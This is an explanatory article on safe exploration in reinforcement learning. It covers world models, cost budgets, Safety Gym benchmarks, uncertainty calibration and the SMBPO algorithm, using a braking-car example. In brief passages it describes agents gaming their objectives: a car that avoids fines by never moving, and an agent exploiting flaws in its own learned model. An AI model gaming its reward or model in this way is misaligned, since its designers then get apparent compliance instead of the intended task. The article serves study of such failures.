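# Safe exploration by imagination: using learned world models to avoid catastrophic actions while learning

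## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous, and what prediction could change

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error while keeping the harm it causes within a set limit, both during and after learning. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, observes the results and gradually favours the actions that turned out well. To improve, the agent must sometimes try actions whose results it does not know. In a video game the worst result is a lost life, but a robot or vehicle can cause an injury that later learning cannot undo.

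One family of methods has the agent try the riskiest actions in a world model, a learned model that predicts what the environment will do next, given the current situation and an action. The agent then makes many of its mistakes inside the model and fewer in the real environment. How much this helps depends on how accurate the predictions are, and a model learned from limited experience will be wrong somewhere.

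### A car that must learn to brake

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use the example of an agent that controls only the speed of a car, which may have a pedestrian ahead. At each moment, the agent's possible actions are to press the accelerator, press the brake or do neither. The state is the part of the situation that matters to the task, such as the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that here might measure the distance covered. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the agent learns by adjusting this rule to increase the return, which is the total reward over time. Many formulations discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards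 count for more.

An agent has to explore, because if it always repeated the best action it had found so far, it would never discover a better one. The simplest method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) points out that most exploration methods don't account for the risk of the actions they try. A car exploring at random would be as likely to accelerate with a pedestrian in front of it as on an empty road.

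A model-free agent learns directly from rewards, without a model of its environment. If such an agent drives a car and is rewarded for distance, every press of the accelerator before its first collision has brought more reward, and nothing in its data links a pedestrian twenty metres ahead with a loss. That link appears only after the car has hit someone, and for many algorithms one accident is not enough. Ray, Achiam and Amodei observe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that standard model-free methods that keep no store of past experience must continue to have unsafe events in order to learn about them. Methods that store experience can learn from the same accident many times, but only after it has happened.

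Yet the agent can learn most of what it needs to prevent the crash without crashing. It can find out on an empty road how quickly the car slows when it brakes, and from that work out that, at its present speed, the car will stop several metres beyond the pedestrian. But it cannot work out that this would be bad. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer supplies the list of unsafe states, which is fairly easy for collisions but much harder for harms that nobody has thought of. A model lets the agent use the list before it reaches one of those states, whereas a model-free learner typically has no way to connect the list with the actions that lead to them.

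The general idea goes back at least a decade. García and Fernández sorted the earlier literature into methods that change what the agent optimises (its worst outcome, for instance, rather than its average one) and methods that change how it explores, using demonstrations, a teacher's advice or some measure of risk. A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included safe exploration in a short list of practical research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They gave the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers, where a little prior knowledge is enough to tell which is safer. Their more practical example was a robot helicopter, which designers can program to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well as long as the designers know every important failure in advance, which they probably would not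 for an agent that runs a power grid. They also warned that more sophisticated exploration may be worse than random exploration, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can do more damage than one that acts at random.

Amodei and colleagues listed simulated exploration as one remedy, in which the agent learns about danger in a simulator and then acts more conservatively in the real world. They added that some real exploration would probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. Ray and colleagues expected the same problem to push training out of simulators altogether in some fields, especially those where machines interact with people. A learned world model partly addresses this problem, because nobody has to write the simulator by hand. But the model needs real experience to learn from, and it has the least data on the dangerous situations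 that the agent has so far avoided.

### Reward, cost and the budget

The obvious way to make an agent careful is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does harm, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post that accompanied a set of test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fare is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. If the fine is very high, the car may never learn to drive, because it can avoid collisions by staying parked. Ray and colleagues add that designers cannot check, before running the algorithm, which fine will produce which level of safety. They prefer to fix the acceptable number of collisions and let the algorithm adjust the fine until the agent stays within that limit.

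The formal version of this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It keeps a second number beside the reward, the cost, which records harm or a broken safety rule at each step. In the form that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, use, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d .$$

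Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and T is the number of steps in an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The first sum is the reward return and the second is the cost return. A person chooses the budget d. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward return among those whose average cost return stays within the budget.

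The budget limits only the average total cost per episode. If every unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 25, a policy can stay within it by taking no unsafe steps in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. That may be acceptable if the result is scraped paintwork, but not if it is injuries. Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints that fit the same framework, such as a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, a limit on the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, or a separate limit for each state. Their experiments use the plain average.

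Someone must also write the cost function, which gives the agent no reason to avoid harms it omits. Critics have therefore argued that constraints only move the difficulty of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements just as it can learn rewards, and that a rule against striking people carries over from one job to the next, whereas a reward for assembling a particular widget does not. They offer the benefits of this approach as a conjecture. It is plausible, but the approach does little about harms that no human judge has yet seen.

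### Safe when, exactly?

Papers on this subject use "safe" to mean at least three different things. The weakest is that the policy stays within the allowed amount of unsafe behavior once training is finished. A car that crashed a thousand times in training but never afterwards would meet this standard, so the standard is sensible only if all the training took place in a simulator rather than in traffic.

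A second aim is to do little harm over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues measure this by the cost rate, the sum of all costs divided by the total number of steps the agent took. With a limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a training run that averages exactly the limit has a cost rate of 0.025. Their runs for the simpler robots lasted ten million steps, so a run at that rate contains 250,000 unsafe steps. They acknowledge that the average over a long run can hide a very unsafe start, and that a steady learner and a wildly unstable one can have the same cost rate.

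Few methods promise that no violation will occur at any moment, which is the strictest requirement and the one a pedestrian would have in mind. As and colleagues define safe exploration as satisfying the constraints throughout learning, but they still use the average constraint in the formula above. Every policy the agent uses, from the first episode on, must have an expected cost within the budget. This rules out reckless policies early in training, but an unlucky episode can still exceed the budget. Even this requirement is stricter than what most of the field delivers. As and colleagues count many CMDP methods based on deep learning, including the world-model agent SafeDreamer, as relaxing it during training.

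### What an agent can do with a world model

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990, and in 2018 he and David Ha revived it with an agent that learned to play a video game inside a simulation generated by its own model. A world model takes the current state and a proposed action and predicts the next state. The agent can then choose an action for the predicted state, feed both back into the model, and repeat the process. This produces an imagined rollout, which is a sequence of states, rewards and costs generated without any action in the real environment. Adding up the predicted costs estimates the cost return of a policy the agent has not yet tried.

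The justification is the simulation lemma, which Thomas and colleagues summarise roughly as follows: if the model's predictions are close to the true behaviour of the environment, then the return it predicts for a policy is close to the return the policy would really earn. This condition can fail because each prediction becomes the input to the next, so small errors can grow along the rollout. A useful model should therefore also estimate its epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data.

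An agent can use imagined rollouts to plan. Before each step, it compares several possible sequences of actions inside the model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again. The car would compare "accelerate, accelerate, brake" with "brake, brake, brake" and find that only the second stops it short of the pedestrian. This requires computation at every step, and As and colleagues describe existing safe planners of this type as computationally demanding to run in real time.

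An agent can also train its policy on rollouts imagined by the model, alone or mixed with real experience, and then act without looking ahead. Thomas and colleagues do this with rollouts only ten steps long that start from states the agent has really visited. Acting is fast, but errors in the model carry over into the policy, and the agent doesn't check its actions against predictions before taking them.

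The third use of the model is to block dangerous actions. A policy trained by any method proposes an action, and a separate check predicts where it leads and replaces it if the prediction looks too risky. Amodei and colleagues sketched a version of this in 2016, in which a helicopter with a model and a trusted policy may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could still pull it out. Designers can add such a filter to almost any existing algorithm. As and colleagues object that filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad, because the check keeps the agent safe without steering it towards anything worth learning. The three uses can be combined freely, and several recent systems rely on more than one.

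### The tasks on which most results rest

Researchers need a common set of tasks to compare such methods. In safe reinforcement learning, they have mostly used Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, and its successors. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists Safety Gym among the field's most popular public benchmarks.

Safety Gym uses a physics simulator in which a robot has to cross a cluttered floor and do a job. The robot is either Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, or Doggo, which has four legs and must learn to walk before it can do anything else. The job is to reach a series of goal positions, press the right button among several, or push a box to a target. The obstacles are hazards (circles on the floor that the robot must not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving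 objects called gremlins. The robot's simulated sensors detect the objects around it by type. By default, each kind of unsafe contact adds a cost of 1 per step, and the layout changes at random with every episode, so memorising a route does not help. Eighteen of the environments have constraints. Half of these contain some dangerous objects, and the other half contain many, densely scattered.

Ray and colleagues tested several model-free algorithms on these tasks with a budget of 25, including PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and PPO with the self-adjusting fine. Averaged over the eighteen environments, the fine cut the final policy's excess over the budget to under 3 per cent of plain PPO's, but it also cut the return to 24 per cent. On the Doggo tasks the return was zero, so the robot came close to meeting its budget by achieving nothing. A low cost therefore means little unless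 the return is reported with it. They concluded that methods with a memory or a model deserved particular attention, because without them agents would have to keep having accidents to get information.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged the suite. It added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and new tasks. In some of these the robot sees only through a camera, and in others it must obey a speed limit. There are also tasks for several agents at once, including one in which a pair of robotic hands must pass a ball without bending certain finger joints too far. The adjustable fine worked well in the speed-limit tasks, with 98 per cent less cost and 45 per cent less reward than plain PPO. It did worse at navigation, going over budget in six of the twenty navigation tasks in the paper's tabulated single-agent results. It stayed within budget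 in a button-pressing task for the Car robot, but earned only about 1 per cent of plain PPO's reward.

Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulated tasks may not transfer to complex, safety-critical applications. A more specific reason for caution is that every episode in the Safety Gym experiments lasts its full 1,000 steps whatever the robot does, so a robot that drives through a hazard has 1 added to its violation total and carries on towards the goal. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent limits frequent, minor harms. It does not include accidents after which the agent cannot continue, like the one the car in the first example has to avoid.

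## How a world model predicts consequences and signals its own uncertainty

In the first example, the world model has to predict where the car will end up if it brakes and indicate how far to trust that prediction. World models learn to do both from transitions, which are records of a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. Most safe-exploration methods use one of three types of world model. Gaussian processes suit problems that can be described with a few numbers, ensembles of neural networks handle larger states and more data, and recurrent latent models work from camera images.

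### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new situation with every situation in its data. Its input is a state and an action, written together as x. For each coordinate of the next state it returns a mean μ, which is the best guess, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far the truth may plausibly lie from that guess. A person chooses the kernel k(x, x′), a function that is large for similar situations and near zero for unrelated ones. Braking at 30 km/h and braking at 32 km/h would count as similar. After n transitions the formulas, as As and colleagues give them, are

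$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^{\top}(K_n+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1}y_n, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^{\top}(K_n+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1}k_n(x).$$

Here k_n(x) is the vector of similarities between x and each past situation, K_n is the matrix of similarities among the past situations, y_n is the vector of outcomes, σ_ε² is the variance of the noise in them, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past outcomes. The variance starts at k(x, x), the uncertainty before any data, and falls with every relevant observation. Suppose k(x, x) is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the agent has made a single observation. The variance is then 1 − 0.81/1.01, or about 0.2, at a new point whose similarity to the observed one is 0.9, and 0.99 at a point whose similarity is 0.1.

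The variance formula does not include the outcomes y. For a fixed kernel, σ therefore depends on where the agent has been and not on what happened there, so a surprising result moves the mean but does not widen the range. The data go straight into the formulas, so the model needs little training in the usual sense, though designers often tune the kernel's settings to fit. The drawback is that inverting the matrix becomes slow as transitions accumulate. As and colleagues use Gaussian processes for a pendulum and for a pole on a cart, and neural networks when the agent has to work from images.

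### Ensembles of neural networks

A neural network can take the same input and return the same two quantities, a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the next state. Training adjusts its weights to make the observed next states as probable as possible under the predicted distribution. For one coordinate with observed value y, that amounts to minimising

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2 .$$

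The first term penalises errors, but less heavily where the predicted variance is large, and the second term penalises a large variance. The network therefore learns to predict a larger variance where outcomes vary more, but only for situations in its training data. In an unfamiliar state, training has not constrained the predicted variance, which may be very small even when the mean is badly wrong.

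The usual remedy is to train several networks from different random starting weights. Because they all fit the same transitions, their predictions are similar near the data but can differ elsewhere. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) uses an ensemble of this type that Kurtland Chua and colleagues published the year before. To simulate a rollout, the planner passes many copies of the current state through the networks. In the variant that Malik and colleagues use, it then replaces the resulting next states with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, draws new copies from that distribution and repeats the process.

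### Recurrent latent models and the cost head

Even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to driving. Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents compress each image into a short code and make their predictions in terms of that code. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adapted the third version, DreamerV3, to problems with a cost.

At each step, an encoder turns the observation o_t into a latent code z_t, which in SafeDreamer consists of 48 variables with 48 possible values each. The model also has a memory, the recurrent state h_t, which it computes from the previous memory, code and action. This lets it keep track of a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van. Another network predicts the code from the memory alone, giving ẑ_t. Several output networks, called decoders or heads, take the full model state s_t = (h_t, z_t) and reconstruct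 the image, predict the reward and, in SafeDreamer, predict the cost. An imagined rollout has no new image to encode, so the model uses ẑ_t in place of z_t.

One loss function trains all of these parts together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \alpha_q \mathrm{KL}[z_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)] + \alpha_p \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t] - \beta_o \ln O(o_t|s_t) - \beta_r \ln R(r_t|s_t) - \beta_c \ln C(c_t|s_t).$$

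KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and sg marks a quantity held fixed in that term. The term with weight α_p (0.5) trains the predictor to match the encoder, while the one with weight α_q (0.1) weakly trains the encoder to produce codes that are easy to predict. The last three terms, each with weight 1, train the model to reproduce the image, the reward and the cost.

The compression can discard a hazard. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the agent needs to choose a safe action. A distant pedestrian occupies only a few pixels, so leaving him out barely raises the image term of the model's training loss. Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state both strongly affected how far SafeDreamer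 could reduce costs.

A method doesn't need a cost head if the cost is a known function of the state, such as whether the agent is within a metre of a pedestrian, because the agent can apply that function to the predicted state. The theory of As and colleagues assumes this, and Huang and colleagues compute the cost from the reconstructed observation when the input is a short list of sensor readings. With images, the model has to learn which ones are costly, and it sees few costly examples. SafeDreamer trains on batches of 1,024 steps (64 sequences of 16). At a cost rate of 0.025, about 26 of those steps carry a cost. At 0.001 about one does, so a head that always predicted zero would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

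Huang and colleagues say that the sparse, uneven distribution of costs makes it hard to directly regress the values of the cost critic, the learned function that estimates total future cost. Following DreamerV3, they shrink large values with a logarithm and have the network output probabilities over a fixed grid of values instead of a single number.

The learned cost functions can also err in the opposite direction and may predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state. With a budget of zero, the planner might then reject every plan, including standing still. Huang and colleagues therefore set the budget for image tasks at 2.0, which led to nearly zero real cost in their experiments. This setting is workable when the harm is a scraped vase, but the budget then partly compensates for the model's errors and no longer reflects only how much harm people will accept.

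### Uncertainty that more data can reduce

A world model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. One is randomness in the environment, called aleatoric uncertainty. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and data on a thousand other pedestrians does not settle what this one will do. The other is lack of experience, called epistemic uncertainty. If a car has never braked on ice, its model has no data on how far it will slide, but a few careful stops would provide some. A cautious driver should allow for both kinds, but exploration can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

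An agent that confuses randomness with its own lack of knowledge explores badly. If it earns an exploration bonus wherever its predictions fail, it will keep returning to a source of pure noise, which researchers call the "noisy TV" problem. Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks largely avoids this. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses networks that each predict a single outcome and learn by minimising squared error. If the outcome is a coin toss between 0 and 1, every network eventually predicts 0.5. The outcome is still unpredictable, but the networks agree, so the measured uncertainty is close to zero.

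Suppose that five networks predict the car will stop 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 metres short of the pedestrian. The mean is 0.6 metres. The squared deviations are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0.16, which average 0.044, and the square root gives a spread of about 0.21 metres. Some formulas, including the one Liu and colleagues use, divide by one less than the number of networks, which would make the spread 0.23 metres. Almost three quarters of the total squared deviation comes from the network that predicted 1.0 metres, so with this few networks the spread is only a rough estimate of uncertainty.

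If each network predicts a variance as well as a mean, the two kinds of uncertainty can be estimated separately. The average of the predicted variances estimates the randomness, the variance of the predicted means across networks estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the total is their sum. A single Dreamer model gives only a distribution over its next latent code, which describes how varied the outcomes were in its data. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, As and colleagues train several complete latent models, whereas Liu and colleagues attach five small networks to a single latent model.

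### Calibrated models

A safety argument needs more than a number that rises in unfamiliar places, because the range around the prediction must really contain the truth. As and colleagues make this exact by defining a set of plausible models, which contains every function f that stays within β times σ of the mean:

$$\mathcal{Q}_n = \{\, f : |\mu_{n,j}(x) - f_j(x)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(x) \ \text{for all } x \text{ and all coordinates } j \,\}.$$

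The model is well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen small δ, the true dynamics lie in this set after every episode. The choice of β can determine whether the predicted range includes a collision. In the example, β = 2 gives clearances from 0.18 to 1.02 metres, while β = 3 gives a range that starts just below zero.

This definition is demanding because the truth must lie within the band for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. For a Gaussian process, As and colleagues can rely on a theorem that a suitable β exists if the kernel can represent the true dynamics and their complexity (formally, their norm in the kernel's function space) is below a known bound B. They also assume that the noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing a suitable kernel and bound, and data from familiar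 situations cannot confirm that either is right elsewhere. For example, a kernel chosen for smooth changes would poorly represent tyres that grip and then suddenly slide.

No such theorem supports the neural version. As and colleagues treat the networks in the ensemble as the only plausible models. The true dynamics are almost certainly not among them, and the hope is that the networks differ from one another by at least as much as they err. They may not, because networks with the same architecture and data can make the same mistake. As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with randomly initialised networks and no prior knowledge, so they give the agent 200,000 warm-up steps, under 5 per cent of all its data, in which unsafe behaviour is not penalised.

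### Correcting the stated range

Designers can test neural networks for a weaker property, which is whether a range that should contain 90 per cent of outcomes does so. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) describes a way to correct a model that fails this test, without retraining it. The method compares past predictions with what happened and counts, at each confidence level, how many outcomes fell below the predicted limit. Suppose a car should exceed the predicted stopping distance only 5 per cent of the time, but does so in 20 of 100 trials. The correction relabels that distance as the 80 per cent limit, and the true 95 per cent limit lies further out. Repeating this at every level produces a curve R that converts predicted probabilities into observed ones.

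Kuleshov and colleagues tested the recalibration method on eight standard datasets. They measured calibration error as the sum of squared gaps between nominal and observed frequencies. An ensemble of five networks had errors between 0.027 and 0.242, so using an ensemble does not guarantee calibration. A single network with random dropout, another common way to estimate uncertainty, had errors between 0.015 and 0.065 after recalibration, lower than the ensemble's on every dataset. Recalibration made a simple linear model slightly worse on two of the eight datasets.

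Recalibration comes with a guarantee only when there are enough independent examples from the same distribution as future cases. An exploring agent breaks this condition because each new policy takes it to new states. Malik and colleagues therefore repeat the correction after each trial. They split the transitions collected so far into two parts, train the model on one, fit R on the other and plan with the corrected model. Added to the ensemble described above, this brought HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, to near-optimal performance in about 180,000 steps, which they report is half as many as the previous best method needed. In a supermarket stock-ordering task, recalibration cut the total of spoiled goods and unmet demand from 20,506 units to 16,793. The uncorrected planner wasted less food but ran out of stock almost twice as often.

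These experiments measured reward, not safety. Malik and colleagues do note that if the agent's 90 per cent range for the next state lies inside a safe area but is miscalibrated, the agent is more likely to end up in a failure state. Even perfect calibration in this sense is much weaker than the band that As and colleagues require, because it concerns the average over all situations. A 90 per cent range can be right overall while most of its misses occur close to pedestrians. Malik and colleagues also correct each coordinate of the state separately, because correcting them jointly is intractable without approximations. The car's speed and its distance from pedestrians could therefore each be well calibrated while the car is both fast and close more often than the model predicts.

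A model can also be calibrated but useless. For example, a model that always predicted the overall distribution of stopping distances, regardless of the situation, would pass the calibration test. Predictions must also be sharp, meaning that their ranges are as narrow as the evidence allows, because a car that always allowed for its longest recorded stopping distance would hardly move.

### Marking the edge of a model's knowledge

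Liu and colleagues use disagreement among small networks to mark the region where a world model's predictions are reliable, which they call the knowledge boundary. They add five of these networks to DreamerV3. Each takes the latent state and an action and predicts the encoder's output for the next observation, and the variance of the five predictions is the uncertainty u.

During learning, u has two opposite uses. It is added to the reward, with an adjustable weight, as an exploration bonus that draws the agent towards situations the model does not yet predict well. It also filters imagined rollouts out of the policy's training data. Since errors grow along a rollout, Liu and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of u for each imagined step and flag a state when its u exceeds that step's mean by more than two standard deviations. They discard a rollout if at least a quarter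 of its states are flagged (four states in a 15-step rollout). Using one threshold for all steps worked less well. Increasing the ensemble from three networks to five helped, but using seven or ten gave little further improvement.

They tested the agent on highway driving in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with 100,000 training steps and five runs.

| Method | Reward | Distance (m) | Crash intensity |
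|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 | 2,449 |
| HarmonyDream (another Dreamer variant) | 413 | 426 | 3,128 |
| Liu and colleagues | 476 | 502 | 3,064 |

The new agent earned 27 per cent more reward than DreamerV3 and drove 28 per cent further, but its crash intensity was 25 per cent higher. Crash intensity per metre was nearly equal (6.1 for the new agent and 6.3 for DreamerV3), so much of the increase may come from driving further. Better estimates of where the model was reliable did not make the driving clearly safer. The method has no separate penalty for crashes or limit on them, so only the reward can discourage them. On other benchmarks, the agent beat all the listed competitors in four of six robot-control tasks and four of five Atari games, although Liu and colleagues had chosen those tasks because DreamerV3 did poorly on them.

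The filter's threshold is also relative. It removes rollouts that are unusually uncertain compared with others at the same depth, so it would keep most rollouts even if the model were unreliable everywhere. For an agent that has so far avoided accidents, imagined accidents are likely to be among the most uncertain rollouts, so a filter of this type could remove the examples the agent most needs to learn from.

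## How far ahead the agent must look to avoid a disaster

A crash can become unavoidable while the car is still some distance from the pedestrian. Suppose the agent cannot steer, the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second. The car then needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop, so if the pedestrian is 8 metres ahead, it will hit him even if it brakes at once. The agent therefore has to predict the crash while the car still has room to stop, but its model's predictions become less reliable with each extra step.

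### States with no way out

Thomas and colleagues call a state a safety violation if it is on the engineer's list of unsafe states, such as a collision. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not on the list but every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation. The car 8 metres from the pedestrian is in such a state. The engineer does not have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing in advance how the car moves.

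The main assumption is that disaster follows an irrecoverable state fairly quickly. Every such state must lead to a violation within some fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does. For the car, H* is at most the time it takes to stop from top speed. If the car takes two seconds to stop from 10 metres per second and the agent chooses ten actions a second, H* is at most 20 steps. With a perfect model, the agent could test any action by checking whether every 20-step continuation leads to a collision.

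The assumption is reasonable for cars and for robots that may fall over, but much less useful where harm builds up slowly. A spacecraft that has burned too much fuel may be doomed months before anything on the engineer's list happens, and no learned model could predict every step in between.

### How large the penalty must be

Penalties are hard to choose by hand, but Thomas and colleagues show that H* determines how large the penalty must be. They alter the problem so that, after a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives a reward of −C at every later step. C must be large enough that an unsafe action, meaning one that leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state, never looks better than a safe one.

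At best, an unsafe action earns the maximum reward r_max for H* steps and −C from then on. Discounted by γ and added up, this comes to

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}-\frac{\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\,C.$$

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever, so even at the minimum reward r_min it can earn r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is always better if this exceeds the first quantity, which rearranges to

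$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if H* is 10, 1.7 if it is 100 and 151 if it is 500. C must grow with H* because discounting multiplies the penalty for a crash H* steps away by γ^H*. The agent receives the penalty at every step after the crash, so a value of 0.11 adds up to about 10.6 at the moment of impact. Discounted back ten steps, that total is 9.6, which exactly cancels ten steps of full reward.

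If the designers underestimate H*, a policy that crashes can be worth more than a safe one. Suppose they set C for an H* of 10, but some crashes take 100 steps to happen. A hundred steps of full reward followed by a crash would then be worth about 60, while a safe policy that earned half the maximum reward forever would be worth 50.

Setting C far too high slows learning. When Thomas and colleagues compared different fixed values, larger ones led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent learned the task more slowly. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) found the same trade-off in a small grid world with lava. It derives a minimum penalty for undiscounted tasks that end at either a goal or an unsafe state. This minimum increases with the longest time the agent may take to finish, and it is also higher when the agent's choices have less influence on whether it finishes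 safely. The agent estimates the penalty without a world model and applies it only after entering an unsafe state, so it still has to learn from real accidents.

A similar penalty can discourage a robot from getting stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) penalizes irreversible states to reduce how often a person has to supervise or rescue a robot that is learning by itself.

### Judging an action by its worst plausible result

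The derivation so far assumes the agent knows the true dynamics. To allow for a learned model, Thomas and colleagues have the model return a set of possible next states, T̂(s, a), instead of a single prediction. They call the model calibrated if this set contains the true next state for every state and action. This requirement is as demanding as the one on the band of plausible models in the previous section.

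The agent then estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action, which is the total discounted reward it can expect afterwards, by repeatedly applying an update that they name "Bellmin". Each round replaces the old estimate as follows:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}V(s'),\qquad\text{where } V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Here r̃ is the reward with the penalty included. The maximum means the agent will choose its best action in the next state, and the minimum means it assumes the worst next state the model allows. Each application multiplies the gap between any two estimates by at most γ, so repeated applications converge to a single answer, Q̲*. Since the true next state is always in the set, Q̲* never overestimates the true value of an action.

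Their main theorem follows from this. If at least one action in a state has a Q̲* of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, then the action with the highest Q̲* is safe. The choice of C keeps the true value of every unsafe action below that threshold, and Q̲* is never higher than the true value, so an unsafe action cannot have the highest Q̲*.

The theorem applies only if some action reaches the threshold, which limits it considerably. With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is zero. In an unfamiliar state, the set of possible results must be wide to be sure of including the true one. If the set includes even one collision, the action's value falls to about −9.5 or lower (for an H* of 10 and the smallest sufficient penalty). When every action could plausibly lead to a collision, none reaches zero and the theorem does not apply. Thomas and colleagues think it plausible that the condition holds in states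 the agent has already visited, but an exploring agent keeps leaving those states. The theorem can guarantee that the next state is safe, but not that the model's predictions there will be precise enough to identify a safe action.

The theorem also assumes that the environment is deterministic, but pedestrians do not behave deterministically. An appendix sketches an extension in which a situation counts as irrecoverable if, whatever the agent does, the chance of a violation is at least p, and that violation comes within H steps with probability at least q. The sketch does not yet work. To obtain C, it divides by qγ^H − p, which is negative because the appendix also states that q cannot exceed p. For rewards between 0 and 1, no positive penalty then satisfies the requirement. The underlying difficulty is that an action just under the limit is almost as dangerous as one just over it, so a penalty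 for crashing deters both about equally.

### Errors that grow with every step

These arguments favour a long horizon, since the agent must look at least H* steps ahead. But the model's errors grow along a rollout, which is a reason to keep the horizon short. They grow partly because the model's own predictions can lead it into situations unlike any in its data.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the error can become. Suppose that the model is never wrong by more than Δ in a single step, and that one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states by at most K. The error after n steps is then at most

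$$\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}).$$

With a one-step error of 0.01 and a growth factor of K = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. If these are metres, the car can plan around an error of 0.16 metres but not one of 11.6 metres, which is longer than its stopping distance. The growth factor matters more than the one-step error. With K = 1, the bound after 50 steps is only 0.5, and with K = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1. The bound grows quickly for a robot about to topple, because a small difference in its lean soon becomes a large one.

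The bound describes the worst case, and real errors are often smaller, although Asadi and colleagues prove that it cannot be improved for linear, deterministic models. It also holds only if the one-step error stays below Δ everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives compounding error as a reason to keep rollouts short, and adds that heavy planning in a flawed model can lead the agent to exploit the flaws.

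*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes a model that predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions directly, instead of feeding each prediction back into the model. In the paper's bound on the error in a policy's estimated value, this reduces the multiplier on one of two terms from 45 to 9 for a ten-step horizon, and from 1,225 to 49 for fifty steps. The other term keeps the larger multiplier but shrinks as data accumulate. The multi-step model also predicted more accurately in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task.

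### SMBPO: ten imagined steps at a time

Thomas and colleagues turned their theory into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, or SMBPO. It adds the penalty to MBPO, an earlier method by Michael Janner and colleagues that trains a policy on short imagined rollouts.

The agent first collects real data by taking random actions. After each later episode, it retrains an ensemble of neural networks on all its data and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards it has seen. It then picks states from its real data and imagines ten steps from each, using a randomly chosen network for every step. A critic learns the value of actions from 10 per cent real and 90 per cent imagined steps. When a step ends in a violation, the algorithm sets the value of that state directly to −C/(1 − γ), the total of all future penalties. The policy learns to choose actions with high values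 according to the critic.

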